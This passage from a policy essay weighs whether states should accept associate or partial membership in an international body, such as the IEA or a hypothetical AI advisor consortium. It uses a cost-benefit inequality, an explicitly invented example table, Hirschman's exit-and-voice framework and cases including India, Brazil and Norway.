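These cases suggest a simple condition. A state accepts partial membership if the value of output access, plus the influence it expects to have, less fees and obligations, is worth at least its outside option. As an inequality:

A + I − C ≥ B

Here A is the value of output access, reduced by the chance that the members withdraw it. I is expected influence, which is the chance that taking part changes a decision multiplied by the value of that change. If a seat gives a 2% chance of making a change worth $500 million, it adds $10 million. C is the cost of fees and obligations, and B is the value of the outside option. If joining would require a state to give up its own AI project, the project's value belongs in B, not also in C.

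The invented figures below, in millions of dollars a year, show how differently three states could view the same kind of offer.

| State | Access (A) | Influence (I) | Costs (C) | Total | Outside option (B) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small poor state | 60 | 1 | 5 | 56 | 20 | Accepts |
| Large middle power | 900 | 50 | 200 | 750 | 700 | Just accepts |
| Rival great power | 500 | 10 | 100 | 410 | 3,000 | Refuses |

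The small poor state accepts despite having almost no influence, because its only alternative is a weaker open model. It would still accept if the members raised its costs from $5 million to $40 million. Its signature is therefore very little evidence of whether it considers the terms fair, and a consortium would be wrong to cite dozens of such signatures as proof of consent.

The large middle power is much closer to refusing. If it believed it had a 10% chance of losing access in any year, the expected value of access would fall to $810 million and the total to $660 million, less than its outside option. A longer notice period might then do more to keep it than another speaking right. It could also improve its outside option by investing with other middle powers, and even a credible plan to do so might get it a better offer.

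The rival great power refuses because the offer requires it to stop its own project. More speaking time would not change its mind. The members would have to offer it real control over the advisor, and they would probably rather do without its agreement. If the status had no such condition, a rival could keep its own project and take an observer seat just to find out what the members were doing. China could accept association with the IEA in 2015 partly because it was non-binding and did not restrict Chinese energy policy.

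The inequality explains whether a state accepts, but not whether it is satisfied. India accepted association in 2017 and asked for more in 2023, which is consistent because a state that has joined compares its position with full membership as well as with leaving. It will ask for promotion if the extra value of full membership, multiplied by the chance of getting it, outweighs the effort of asking. Writing a letter takes little effort, so large associates are likely to ask even when they have done quite well as associates.

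The condition also leaves out pride, which a government may value for its own sake or because its voters do. Palestine kept seeking full UN membership after gaining almost every right except a vote, in large part because it wanted recognition as a state. Such a government would object to the lower rank itself, and a generous quota of answers might not make up for it.

### Exit, voice and choosing one's friends

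The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a company, party or state can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and loyalty may lead them to stay and complain for longer. Voice works better when the people in charge believe the speaker might leave and that this would hurt them.

Before the IEA's February 2026 meeting, the United States threatened to quit unless the agency did less to promote action on climate change. Ministers had made climate change their top priority in 2024, but at the 2026 meeting they issued no joint communiqué, and the chair's summary mentioned climate change only once, according to E&E News' *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities*. The summary still records that a large majority of ministers stressed the need for an energy transition to combat climate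 change, and they asked the agency to continue its work on emissions.

The United States has a vote and can also threaten to leave, so the episode does not show what a threat alone would achieve. But its vote could not have forced the others to drop a priority they shared, and the prospect of losing their most powerful member apparently did much to persuade them. A small associate could make the same speech and the same threat with very little effect, since the agency would lose hardly any data, money or prestige if that associate left.

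Large associates can make a stronger threat to leave. Birol often says that the "IEA family" now accounts for over 80% of the world's energy use, up from less than 40% ten years earlier (IEA). Most of the increase comes from associates such as China and India. If those two left, the agency could no longer claim to speak with most of the world's energy users. That gives India some leverage in its application for full membership, but only while members believe it might leave, and applying suggests that it wants to stay.

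Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice, because the most demanding and articulate critics are often the first to leave. A group of outsiders can be weakened similarly when some of them are promoted to voting membership. Malaysia lost potential allies this way when Brazil, China and India gained votes under the Antarctic Treaty. The associates of an AI advisor consortium would bargain best as a group, but the members would have a strong incentive to promote the strongest associates one at a time.

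Geopolitics is likely to influence who is promoted. In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that states choose fellow members partly on this basis, even in economic organisations. Using membership data from many organisations, she finds that states with similar security interests are more likely to belong to the same ones. Vague entry conditions let members admit a friend and turn away a rival without openly changing the rules. One of her main cases is the OECD, which a state must belong to before it can join the IEA.

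India's application partly fits her argument. The Indian Express reports that the subject has come up in India's talks with the United States, so it involves diplomacy as well as technical questions about oil storage. But the OECD rule is fairly clear, and it has delayed a country whose application the members say they welcome. Before accepting an associate seat as a first step, an excluded state should probably check whether the rules allow promotion to full membership and whether the members who would have to agree have any reason to want it.

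### Is the seat worth taking?

Much of the case for partial membership is that a state's officials get to know the people who run the organisation, hear about plans early and can show that their state would be a reliable member. Brazil spent more than eight years as an associate before the IEA agreed to start its accession. Even Nigeria, an oil exporter, has become an associate, though importers created the agency to protect themselves from exporters. It joined in July 2026 as the 14th associate and the first from the exporters' group OPEC, according to TimesLIVE's *Nigeria becomes first Opec member to join IEA as an associate* (2026).

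Associate status may never lead to full membership. India has also been an associate since 2017, and it is still waiting for a change that any single member can block. Brazil might have been invited even if it had never been an associate, because the members wanted a major energy producer. These doubts are a reason for an excluded state to ask for a timetable for full membership, with conditions it can meet by its own efforts. They are a weaker reason to refuse associate status, unless refusing would improve the state's chances of full membership.

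Associates also gain useful knowledge, even if they never become full members. At the IEA they can test their response to an oil shortage in joint exercises, improve their energy statistics and send officials to work at the agency. Associates of an AI advisor consortium could learn which questions the system answers well, how to check its advice and how to organise a ministry around it. They would then be better prepared to use a rival system, or to build one together.

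Learning can make a state more dependent too. Officials who have spent ten years working with one advisor may lose the ability to do without it, and the state's outside option would then get worse every year. The state could avoid some of this by keeping its own experts and regularly using other systems. A rich country could do that quite easily, but a poor one might have joined because it could not afford experts.

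The most serious objection to accepting partial membership is that it gives an organisation legitimacy without giving the new participants any power. For example, by the IEA's own numbers, roughly half of the energy use in its figure of more than 80% takes place in countries that have no vote on its Governing Board. An AI advisor consortium could make a similar claim about the share of humanity it "represents", and the survey experiments suggest that the public might well be impressed.

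If the members want the legitimacy that associates would bring, associates can set conditions for joining. They could refuse to sign unless the agreement guaranteed access on written terms and barred the consortium from ever counting them as supporters of decisions on which they had no vote. This works only if enough states refuse together. A small country that refused alone would lose its access while its neighbours signed, and it would hardly damage the consortium's reputation.

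Partial membership may also delay reform by making exclusion bearable. Norway's experience gives this some support, since the 2012 committee found that the EEA had kept European questions out of political debate. A government that receives most of what it needs has less reason to fight for a vote. Unless a few such governments press for reform, the poorest outsiders may never be heard.

India, however, still applied for a vote after more than six years of attending meetings, and by then it probably knew better which decisions it was excluded from. States that want a vote badly enough seem to keep asking for one after they are admitted to meetings. The risk of delay is greater for states like Norway, whose governments can accept the arrangement, and for small states that are afraid to complain because the members could take away their access.
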